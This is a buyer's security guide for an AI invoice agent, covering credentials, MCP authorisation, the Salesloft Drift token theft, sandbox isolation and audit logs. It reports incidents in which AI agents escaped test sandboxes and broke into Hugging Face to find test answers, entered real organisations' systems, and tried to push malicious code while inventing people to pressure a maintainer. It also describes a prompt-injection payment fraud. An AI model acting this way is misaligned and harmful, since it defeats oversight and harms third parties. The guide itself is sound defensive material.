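| An intermediary that makes the call for the agent | The intermediary's operator | From the agent, only the ability to request permitted calls; from the intermediary itself, every secret it holds |

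The model never needs to see a credential, so credentials usually get into prompts by accident. For example, a clerk pastes a password into the chat, a supplier emails the login for its invoice portal, or the agent opens a settings file while looking for something else. The software then sends the credential to the model provider with every later request, and a memory feature may save it for future jobs. The firm should replace any credential that reaches a prompt, even if nobody appears to have misused it.

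Credentials in configuration files and environment variables are convenient for engineers but easy for agents to read. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes agents with a tool that prints environment variables and agents with file access broad enough to open settings that contain passwords. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database similarly found the token it used in an unrelated file.

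A vault improves on this because the firm can replace a secret in one place and see which software fetched it. But the vault usually gives the requesting program the secret itself, which then stays in that program's memory. If the agent can inspect that program, a prompt injection could still extract the secret. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes tying agents' credentials to hardware, identifies four failures across five incidents. One of these failures is that the agent and neighbouring code can read the credentials.

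An intermediary avoids this by never giving the agent the credential. The agent sends it a request such as "fetch order 4471". The intermediary checks the request, attaches the credential, calls the purchase-order system and returns only the order. Zhou and Zhang describe a research design, SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of one operation and the credential's custodian carries out only an operation that matches it.

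This wouldn't have stopped the £4,600 fraud, because the hijacked agent requested calls that the firm allowed. But it limits a thief to those calls, through a channel the firm can monitor and close. The intermediary also becomes the most valuable target in the system, so it needs to be a small program with few administrators, preferably run by the firm. If the agent vendor runs it, the vendor still holds all the firm's tokens.

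### Leaked secrets and fixed keys

GitGuardian searched public files on GitHub and found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 worked. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often tell users to put keys directly into these files.

Many of the working keys probably weren't very valuable. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), about a third were for three web-search and page-reading services, where a thief would mostly get free searches. Another 14% were connection strings for a common type of database, which are much more serious because they usually contain the database's address, user name and password.

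A count of secrets in public code also misses most of the places where firms keep them. Internal code repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret, and about 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began outside code, for example in chat messages and support tickets. GitGuardian benefits from these findings, but the pattern is plausible because people take less care with files they think are private, and they paste passwords into chat when something is broken and a colleague needs access.

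Tool servers can leak credentials too. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) describes an automated check of the code of 10,655 MCP servers. It found widespread leaks of private data, and the paper's case studies include access tokens, API keys and unencrypted login details. The check reads code without running it, so it can show where a secret could escape but not whether anyone stole one.

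Two measurements of how servers authenticate give quite different results:

| | Open-source servers, cited in *Agent Authenticator* | Live remote servers, measured by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Servers examined | 5,205 | 7,973 |
| Static keys or tokens | 53% | 29% |
| OAuth | 8.5% | 30.45% |

The second column comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the survey that Wei and Xiong cite. The remaining servers in that survey had no authentication. The columns probably differ partly because much open-source MCP code runs on the user's own computer, where static keys are usual. The second column is more relevant to a buyer connecting to a commercial remote server, but even there, nearly half of the servers with any authentication relied on static keys.

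Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was an internal customer database exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

The overlap rule only works if each request identifies both the user and the agent. OAuth has an extension for this called token exchange. Suppose a clerk who can release payments of up to £10,000 starts the agent on one batch of invoices.

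1. The clerk logs in, and the firm's authorisation server issues a token with the clerk's usual permissions.
2. The agent's software sends that token back to the server with proof of the agent's own identity, and asks for a token for the payment system only.
3. The server checks that this agent may act for this clerk. It then issues a new token, valid for ten minutes, that identifies the clerk as the user and the invoice agent as the party acting for the clerk.
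4. The payment system reads both identities and applies the lower limit, £5,000.

A stolen copy of the new token expires within ten minutes, and the purchase-order system and the mailbox should refuse it. The firm should check what the exchanged token contains, because the extension also allows a version that identifies only the user. With that version, the payment system could not distinguish the agent's payments from the clerk's.

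Token exchange leaves some gaps. The clerk's broad token still exists, so it's safer for an intermediary to do the exchange than for the agent to hold both tokens. The payment system still has to check the payee and amount. When an arriving email starts the agent, no clerk has logged in. In that case, it seems better to record the delegation in the authorisation server and let the agent present only its own credential. Storing a long-lived token for the head of accounts payable would recreate the problem the firm is trying to solve.

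Research designs go further. Zhou and Zhang describe tokens that a holder can narrow but never widen, so an agent could give a sub-agent a more restricted copy without asking the server. Few firms will find such tokens in products today. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three from end to end.

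### What the MCP rules require

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes it as the fifth release. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a vendor can truthfully say that its server supports MCP even if the server requires no login. Remote servers that use authorisation should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. Servers that run on the user's machine should instead take credentials from their environment, which an agent may be able to read.

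When an agent connects to a remote server, its software must name that server in the token request, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The software must not put access tokens in web addresses, which often end up in logs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires secure token storage and recommends short-lived access tokens. It requires rotation of refresh tokens only for "public clients", such as desktop apps, which can't keep a secret of their own. A vendor's cloud service usually can, so the rotation requirement usually doesn't cover it, and the firm has to ask whether the service's refresh tokens are rotated.

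A server must also not pass on the token it receives. Suppose another business runs the MCP server for purchase orders, and that server gets its data from the firm's accounting system. The server must get a separate token for the accounting system rather than forward the agent's token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this rule. If the accounting system accepts forwarded tokens, the agent's software or a thief could call it directly and bypass any limits on the MCP server. The accounting system's records could also attribute requests to the wrong party. And if several services accept the same token, a thief who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

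That rule is right, but it means the server's operator holds its own token for the firm's accounts. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to other services this way. A break-in at any such operator could expose its customers, so the firm should ask each one the same questions about credential storage that it asks the agent vendor.

The July version should help with one common weakness. In the same tests, 96.6% of servers had flaws in dynamic client registration, a feature that lets a program sign itself up with a server. Those servers predate the July version, which discourages the feature but keeps it for older systems. The Model Context Protocol project announced a separate extension that lets an organisation set up MCP servers centrally. A firm that uses it could rely less on individual consent screens like the one behind the Vercel breach.

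The protocol also lets a server ask for more permissions when the agent first needs them, which is better than granting everything at the start. The agent's software should include its earlier permissions in each new request so that it doesn't lose them, which means the token can accumulate permissions over a long job. A firm that wants to limit this buildup should have the agent start each job with a new token.

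### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Drift held an OAuth token for each of these connections.

The attack began months before anyone lost data. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings of Mandiant, the Google incident-response business that Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. In early September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in that environment.

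Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce instances and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and other credentials, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

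Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure, published the most detailed account by a victim. The attacker used Drift's credential to enter Cloudflare's Salesforce system on the evening of 12 August, and over the next few days counted records and learned the system's limits. On 17 August, the attacker downloaded the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then tried to hide this by deleting the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs.

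Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. On 23 August, six days after the download, Cloudflare learned that it was a victim. Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into support cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It found no sign of misuse but replaced them all. It also disconnected every third-party product from its Salesforce system and began replacing their secrets weekly.

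Salesloft at first indicated that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google cancelled those tokens and told Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially stolen. Elastic, a search software company, found no intrusion in its Salesforce system, but the email connection had exposed one inbox, and a few messages in it contained credentials that might still have worked.

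The type of credential also determined who could revoke it. Salesloft invalidated the affected OAuth tokens centrally by changing Drift's own keys. Customers who had connected Drift to another product with an API key had to find each connection and revoke the key themselves in that product. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September, before all of its connections to other products worked again.

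The attacker had a valid token that a supplier had stored, so a firm could have run Salesforce well and still lost its records. The customers' own passwords were not involved, and none of the accounts of the attack describes an AI model misbehaving.

The same kind of theft has happened since. From late October 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Gainsight, another business software company, to enter an undisclosed number of companies' Salesforce systems, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. The Vercel breach of April 2026 also began with a token stolen from a supplier.

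### What would have limited the theft

Shorter-lived access tokens alone wouldn't have protected Cloudflare's data, since even a five-minute token would have outlasted the final download. Weekly replacement is more useful but still unreliable. The attacker had access for about four and a half days before the download, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling within that period. An attacker who was still in Drift's systems might also have copied the new token.

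Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how the attacker tried to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system. The attempts failed because Okta, which sells login software, accepted connections only from approved network addresses. The same restriction would probably have protected Cloudflare, because genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses and the two that the attacker used against Cloudflare are on Salesloft's list of malicious ones.

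Few companies do this, because they have to set it up by hand with information from every vendor, as CyberScoop reported after speaking to Okta's security chief. Many online services don't offer the setting. The restriction also fails if the attacker sends requests from the vendor's own servers.

Another option is to tie the token to the program that asked for it. With a method called DPoP, the program uses a private cryptographic key to sign a short proof with each request. A copied token is useless without that key. Okta, which sells products that support DPoP, recommends it against this kind of theft. But an attacker with as much access to a vendor's systems as the one at Drift might find the key stored beside the token, so the vendor should keep the key in hardware that can sign with it without releasing it.

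For the invoice agent, the address restriction is probably the best first step, if the vendor publishes a fixed list of addresses and the firm's systems support the restriction. It takes some setup time, but it doesn't depend on how well the vendor protects its database. The firm should also scan the agent's mailbox for passwords and keys before connecting it, since the attackers behind the Drift thefts were mainly looking for more credentials.

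### Credential questions

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which credentials does the agent use? | A list with the type, permissions, storage place, expiry date and responsible person for each |
| Can the agent read any of them? | A fake key planted in its settings, and a search of its prompts, outputs and outgoing traffic after a hostile email asks for it |
| Who at the vendor can read the firm's tokens? | A description of the token store, the number of people with access, and an audit report that covers it |
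| Would a stolen token work elsewhere? | A copy of a test token, sent from an unapproved address, that the firm's systems refuse |
| How long could a thief keep access? | The lifetimes of access and refresh tokens, and a test in which an old refresh token fails after renewal |
| Does the payment system know both the user and the agent? | A decoded test token that identifies both and works only at the payment system |
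| Does each tool server refuse tokens meant for other services? | A token for the order system that another MCP server rejects, and the operator's description of how it connects onward |
| Do permissions build up during a job? | The token's scope at the start and end of a long test run |
| Who can withdraw each credential? | A timed practice run that covers every token and API key, carried out without the vendor's help where possible |

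## Isolating the agent from other systems

An intermediary can keep the payment token away from the invoice agent only if the agent's software can't open the intermediary's files or read its memory. Isolation provides that separation and limits the damage the agent can do if someone hijacks it or it makes a bad mistake.

The firm needs to isolate the parts that act on the model's text, which are the vendor's loop software, the browser that opens web pages, and any code the model writes. For example, an invoice agent might write a short program to pull a table out of a badly scanned PDF, then run the program before anyone at the vendor has reviewed it.

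### Process and file limits

A process is a running program. The operating system can run the agent's process under a restricted account that can only read the folder of new invoices and write to one temporary folder. It can also cap the memory and computing time the process uses, so an agent stuck in a loop doesn't slow down other programs on the machine.

File limits stop an agent from using things it finds by accident, as PocketOS's agent did with a token. They also limit the damage a bad request can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. If the agent could write only to the folders that hold the software, it could not have deleted them.

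The agent can still misuse any file in the folders it can access, and file limits don't restrict its network connections. All the processes on a machine also share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could expose every file on the machine.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but ordinary containers still share the machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker usually has to find a flaw in the simulation software to escape a virtual machine, and that software has far fewer places to attack than a kernel does. Containers start faster and cost less, so vendors tend to prefer them. They are reasonable for the vendor's own tested software, but code that a model has just written should run in a virtual machine.

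The vendor can delete either kind after every job. A malicious attachment from one supplier then can't affect the next supplier's invoice, unless the agent has saved something to memory stored elsewhere.

Both kinds fail if they are set up with too much access. A container with administrator rights over its host machine isolates the agent very little, and an agent in a virtual machine with an open internet connection can still attack other systems over the internet.

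### Network rules

A network rule controls where the agent's software may connect. An allow-by-default rule permits every connection except those to listed destinations, while a block-by-default rule permits only connections to destinations someone has approved. Apart from web look-ups, the invoice agent needs to reach only the model provider, its mailbox, the purchase-order system and the payment system, so its list of approved destinations can be very short.

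Blocking connections by default stops a hijacked agent from sending prices to an unknown server or downloading a malicious program. The rule should cover the firm's internal network too, since the agent has no reason to connect to payroll. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate domains for high-risk agents, so that an attacker who takes over one can't easily reach another.

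An approved destination can still pass data on to an unapproved one. For example, the agent's mail service can send a message to anyone, and EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service. A rule that allows a provider's address also can't distinguish the firm's account from an attacker's account with the same provider. An intermediary can tell them apart by checking which account each request uses.

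Web searches often run on the servers of the model provider or a search company. These searches don't pass through the sandbox's network connection, so a vendor could truthfully say the sandbox has no internet access even though the agent can search the web.

### Test and live systems

A test environment is a copy of the firm's systems with its own data, accounts and credentials, and no connection to the live systems. The firm can run its trial invoices there without paying anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in a sandbox before live use, then widening their access in phases.

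The separation can fail if the test and live systems share a database, as in the Replit case, or if a token also works on the live system, as at PocketOS. A test agent with real suppliers' addresses might also email those suppliers about invoices that don't exist. The firm should invent its test suppliers and give them web and email addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

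Passing the isolation checks in the test environment doesn't show that the live system has the same limits, so somebody has to repeat the checks after the agent moves there.

### One customer from another

Most vendors run many customers on the same software. The cheapest arrangement is a single database where every record has a customer number and every query filters by that number. If a programmer forgets the filter once, one firm can see another's invoices. Giving each customer a separate database keeps that mistake from exposing other customers' records. Running each job in a separate virtual machine keeps malicious code in one customer's file from reading another's data in memory. The vendor could also install the agent in the firm's own cloud account, which separates customers best but costs more and leaves the firm with more maintenance.

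Agents also store data in places that ordinary business software may lack, such as saved memories, search indexes built from documents, and the machines that run the model's code. A vendor may keep each account's data separate in its main database but later add a memory feature that accounts share. The firm can test for this by entering an invented supplier name in one test account and asking the agent in another about it.

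Separating customers from one another doesn't protect the firm from a break-in at the vendor's central systems. Separate sandboxes wouldn't have stopped the Drift thefts, because the vendor stored many customers' tokens together.

### Harm from inside the sandbox

Even if every isolation layer worked, the invoice agent could send out £200,000 in an hour with no daily cap on the payment system. The agent runs in a virtual machine that can connect only to a short list of approved destinations, and the list includes the payment system because the agent's job is to pay bills. The network rule wouldn't block the payments because they would use an approved connection.

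*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent defeats a security control, from authority failures, in which it uses access it already has to go far beyond its task. Wrong settings should be a separate category because they need a different remedy, which is a check that would have found them. A defeated control needs to be strengthened and backed by a second one, and excessive access requires someone to decide to grant less.

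All three kinds of failure occurred in 2026, during tests in which models were asked to carry out cyberattacks with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The rate of misbehavior in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent that pays bills would misbehave.

### A broken barrier at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The models had no direct internet access in the test environment, according to OpenAI (2026). The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that the sandboxes used to install software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

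Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The sandbox could connect to only a short list of destinations, but the software service on that list had its own internet connection. A buyer should therefore ask which destinations are approved and what each one can reach.

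Agents that OpenAI meant to work alone used the same service to leave messages for one another, share what they had found and divide up the work. A vendor that gives each customer a sandbox but connects all the sandboxes to one shared service has built much the same setup, although OpenAI's agents didn't belong to different customers.

One OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI rebuilt the service by 8 July and resumed testing, but the agents were back on the internet the same day. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert that exposed the agents' activity.

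The company has since added network controls designed so that one compromised program or supporting service can't by itself open a path to the internet. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the invoice agent runs on its vendor's instructions and software, which may not have the same effect.

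The agents tried to get past the barrier mostly when they were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and tasks from that group made up 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. An invoice agent will also get invoices it can't process, such as one for an order that doesn't exist. Its instructions should let it stop and pass the invoice to a clerk, and the firm shouldn't measure it only by how many invoices it clears.

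### A wrong setting at Anthropic's test partner

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. The models didn't have to break through any barrier, because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environment connected to the internet.

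Neither company knew, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first hadn't noticed either, although in the most serious case the model had got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The first review also missed some runs that had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them, from January. The connection had therefore been open in at least one test about six months before anyone looked. A much larger search of roughly 481 million records found no other cases as severe.

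The prompts made things worse by telling the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so models that reached real systems could treat those systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement about the environment may be false.

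In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It took a harsher view in September, after finding that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. In a simulated test with a broken task, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This makes the internet connection more useful for a buyer to check than the model, because a firm can test a network setting in minutes but can't retrain a model.

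### Access wider than intended at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions in a single run, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

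In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The agents ran in virtual machines and didn't try to break out. AISI had switched on internet access so the agents could download tools, and hadn't expected them to use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't reassess it soon enough. Access can become too wide without anyone changing a setting, because a new model can do more with it. The firm that buys the invoice agent could face the same problem after a model update.

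The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring, which AISI hadn't designed to watch the test, eventually detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and used its accounts. Separate virtual machines didn't isolate the runs from each other, because the agents could all read and write on the same public website.

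AISI used to allow internet access in tests by default but now requires a reason for granting it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most of its testing could resume around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. In a later analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The same standard suits a business agent, because its buyer knows less about the model than AISI does.

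### What to ask the vendor

The buyer needs to know who runs the environment, because the agent vendor may rent its sandboxes from another company. That adds a supplier and creates the kind of gap that occurred between Anthropic and Irregular. A written list naming one company responsible for each of the main settings would make it harder for either side to assume that the other has closed a connection.

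The default network rule should block all connections. Anthropic now asks the partners who test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to allow only one outside connection by default, to the model itself, and to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. A business agent needs a few more connections, and the vendor should be able to explain why each is needed.

Before each job, a check inside the sandbox can try to connect to a few forbidden addresses and stop the job if any attempt succeeds. This is better than a screenshot of the settings, which shows only what somebody intended. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before every test. At 40 invoices an hour, a two-second check would add 80 seconds of machine time, which is well worth it to find an open connection on the first day instead of six months later.

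Many vendors commission a yearly security test, but it may cover only the website and the login page. The buyer should ask whether outside testers tried to break out from inside the agent's sandbox, which version they tested and what the vendor fixed afterwards. Anthropic also has its partners instruct the model itself to try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. A small vendor may never have done this, but its answer will at least show how much it relies on the model behaving well.

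Even a good test result has limits, as OpenAI's validated sandbox shows. The vendor should also be able to explain what would still isolate the agent from the firm's other systems if the sandbox failed.

### The invoice agent's web browsing

Web browsing is the part of the invoice agent that most needs isolation, because every page it opens comes from a stranger and may contain a prompt injection or an attack on the browser. The safest choice is still to replace open search with a look-up in an official company register. The firm could set it up like this:

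1. The agent requests a look-up and supplies only a company number.
2. Ordinary software checks that the number has the right format and builds the web address itself, so the agent can't hide a price in it.
3. A browser opens the page in a new virtual machine that holds no files or tokens and can't connect to the firm's network.
4. The network rule allows a connection to the register and blocks all others.
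5. Ordinary software copies the company's name, status and registered address into fixed fields and returns them to the agent. It then deletes the virtual machine.

An attacker who compromised the browser would control only an empty virtual machine that is about to be deleted. Hidden text elsewhere on the page wouldn't reach the model, but the fields still need length and format checks because a fraudster could register a company with a misleading name. If the virtual machine took ten seconds to start, 40 look-ups an hour would add less than seven minutes of waiting per hour.

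Some firms will want the agent to read suppliers' websites as well. An attacker could then plant text on any approved site, and data could leave through a site's contact form. The firm can block form submissions and have the browser return only a few fixed fields, but a clerk could probably check the few new suppliers in the time it takes to maintain the list of sites.

None of this would have prevented the £4,600 fraud, which arrived by email, so the firm still needs a second person to approve changes to bank details.

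### Isolation questions

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who runs the environment where the agent's code and browser run? | A list of the companies involved and the main settings, with one company responsible for each setting |
| What can the agent's software read and write? | A test file placed outside the permitted folders, which the agent fails to open, change or delete |
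| Does code written by the model run in a virtual machine, and what survives the job? | A description of the set-up, and a marker file from one job that the next job can't find |
| What is the default network rule? | The list of approved destinations with a reason for each, and failed connections to an outside address and to the firm's payroll system |
| What can each approved destination reach? | A diagram of onward connections, including shared services and searches that run outside the sandbox |
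| How does the vendor check the settings? | Records of an automatic check before each job, and a test in which someone opens a forbidden connection and the job stops |
| Can the test environment affect anything live? | The test agent's credentials, all of which the live systems refuse |
| Can one customer's data reach another? | Two test accounts, with an invented supplier in one that the agent in the other can't find through search, memory or files |
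| Has an outside party tried to break out? | A dated report on a test that began inside the sandbox, with the version tested and the fixes made |
| Does anyone reconsider the agent's access when the model changes? | A dated review of the approved destinations after the last model update |

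## Logs that show what the agent did and for whom

Suppose a supplier says it never received £4,600, but the firm's accounts show the invoice as paid. To find out what happened, the firm needs an audit log, a protected record of which agent did what, when, with which access and on whose behalf. An investigator should be able to trace the payment to the person, agent, model version, instruction, tool call, credential and approval involved.

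### What an entry contains

The table shows an invented log entry for the £4,600 fraud, in which a note attached to an invoice led the agent to change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account.

| Field | Entry for the payment | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07, by the payment system's clock | The order of events |
| Job and step | Job 58213, step 4, following step 3 | Where to find the rest of the job |
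| Trigger | Email 8841, from outside the firm | What started the agent |
| Person | Head of accounts payable, through standing delegation 7 | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent and model | Invoice agent 3.8, with the model's exact version | Which version to retest |
| Instructions and inputs | Standing instructions version 12, email 8841 and its attachment, order 4519 | What the model had read |
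| Tool call | Release payment: supplier 318, invoice 2140, £4,600, account ending 6021 | What the agent requested |
| Credential | Token number 771 (a label, not the token itself), for payments up to £5,000 | Which access to withdraw |
| Approval | None required under approval rules version 2 | Whether a person checked the payment |
| Result | Paid, with the bank's reference | Whether the money left |

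This payment entry looks normal because the supplier was on file, the amount was within the limit and the token was valid. The clue is in the entry for step 3, where the agent changed supplier 318's account number after reading email 8841. An investigator who had only the payment entries would probably miss the change.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can check whether an agent followed a rule if the log omits a field the rule depends on. For example, a firm might require approval for the first payment after a change of bank details. If its log has no approval field, the firm can't tell afterwards whether the agent got approval, however many other entries the log contains.

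The log should also include refusals and retries. If the agent asks to pay £5,600, gets a refusal and then sends two payments of £2,800, a log of only successful calls would show two ordinary payments.

Long jobs also need a record of what the software leaves out when it condenses a long prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which condensing kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. If an instruction to query duplicate invoices disappeared this way, an investigator would need saved copies of the text from before and after to find out.

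### Why ordinary logs fall short

Most business systems already keep logs, but they usually record only the account that made each change. If the invoice agent uses a clerk's token, the purchase-order system records the change as the clerk's. A shared account is little better, because an entry could come from any of several agents or a nightly script.

Both arrangements are common. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which found that 31% of organisations let agents run under human identities, 43% use shared service accounts, and 68% can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

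Even if the agent has its own account, the log shows who asked for a payment only if each request also identifies that person, as the overlap rule requires.

When agents work in a chain, the record is split further. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a wrong payment caused by decisions of separate planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent has a limited job and its own log, so it's hard to work out which one caused the error. In a similar example from Nian and colleagues, the log records that one agent called an outside service, but not that another agent had given the first one the task.

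The records are also split between companies. The vendor holds the prompts, the model's responses and the list of tool calls. The model provider may keep copies of some of these, and the operator of the purchase-order server has its own log. The firm can see the email, the changed supplier record and the payment. After a wrong payment, it knows what changed but has to ask the vendor why, and the vendor may be partly to blame. The firm needs a contractual right to these records, because a vendor has little reason to hand them over quickly once a dispute has begun.

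### One identifier through every call

A shared job number lets an investigator put the pieces back together. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. When email 8841 arrives, the vendor's software creates job number 58213.
2. It attaches the number to every request in the job, including requests to sub-agents, tool servers and the payment system.
3. Each system saves the number in its own log, along with the number of the step that led to the request.
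4. After the supplier complains, the investigator finds the payment by its bank reference, reads off the job number and searches the other logs for it.

All entries for a job share its job number, and the step numbers show which request led to which. They matter most when several sub-agents work at once, because the times alone won't show which one caused a payment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for one agent calling another, with both kinds of identifier, the two agents' identities, the permissions used and the outcome. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) borrows the same idea from ordinary software tracing, where one request may also pass through many systems.

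The audit trail breaks at any system that doesn't keep the number. Older accounting software may have no field for it, but the firm could put it in an internal note on the payment. The vendor's software supplies the number and could send the wrong one if it had a fault or an attacker controlled it, so the payment system should also record its own time and the token's label.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, suggests asking for a delegation map before an agent goes live. The map shows which agents can call which other agents and tools, where the work crosses a trust boundary, which credentials each stage uses and where permissions narrow. For the invoice agent, one trust boundary lies between the vendor's systems and the firm's. To check the map, ISACA suggests picking one completed workflow and tracing it from the final task back to the original human request. A firm can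 do this with a test payment to find out, before it loses any money, whether the trail stops at one of the vendor's sub-agents.

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much linked records help by simulating 240 agent runs and planting faults in half of them. A log of tool calls alone was enough to find the exact step where the fault began in 16.7% of the faulty runs, and a standard tracing format was enough in 10.8%. Their full records were enough in 98.3%, but in only 48.3% without the fields that link each output to its inputs. The researchers designed both the records and the faults, so a real investigation would probably go less well. The drop is still a good reason to ask a vendor about links between log entries as well as the number of events it logs.

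### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

The investigator can't rely on the agent to explain why it paid the wrong account. The model would base its answer on the text in its prompt, and it has no reliable way to check what caused its earlier request. It might answer that the invoice matched the order, which is true but leaves out the note in the attachment. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the surrounding software writes every record.

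Some models also write out their reasoning before they act. The vendor should keep this text because it may lead the investigator to the right email. However, it can leave out whatever mattered most. Even an accurate log can't show that the note caused the model to change the bank details, only that the model read the note first.

The firm can test whether the note caused the change by repeating the job in a test environment, with and without the note. If the agent changes the bank details in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note is almost certainly the cause. This test works only if the vendor saved the inputs and the model provider still offers the same version of the model.

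The firm should also compare the log with what happened. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes checking that every real change matches a record of an approved and completed action, and that every such record matches a real change. The firm with the invoice agent could run this check daily against its bank statement. A payment with no record suggests that something bypassed the controls, while a record with no payment suggests that the payment failed without raising an error. This check would miss the £4,600 fraud, because the log recorded that payment correctly.

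### Keeping the log safe and affordable

An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence of a mistake, either on an attacker's instructions or during routine cleanup. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it. Software outside the agent's control should write the entries.

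Nian and colleagues rank the protection of logs in four levels:

- With no protection, someone can change an entry without leaving a trace.
- An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones.
- In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the one before, so a change to an old entry no longer fits the entries after it.
- A signed log also carries digital signatures, which an outsider can check without relying on the system that produced the log.

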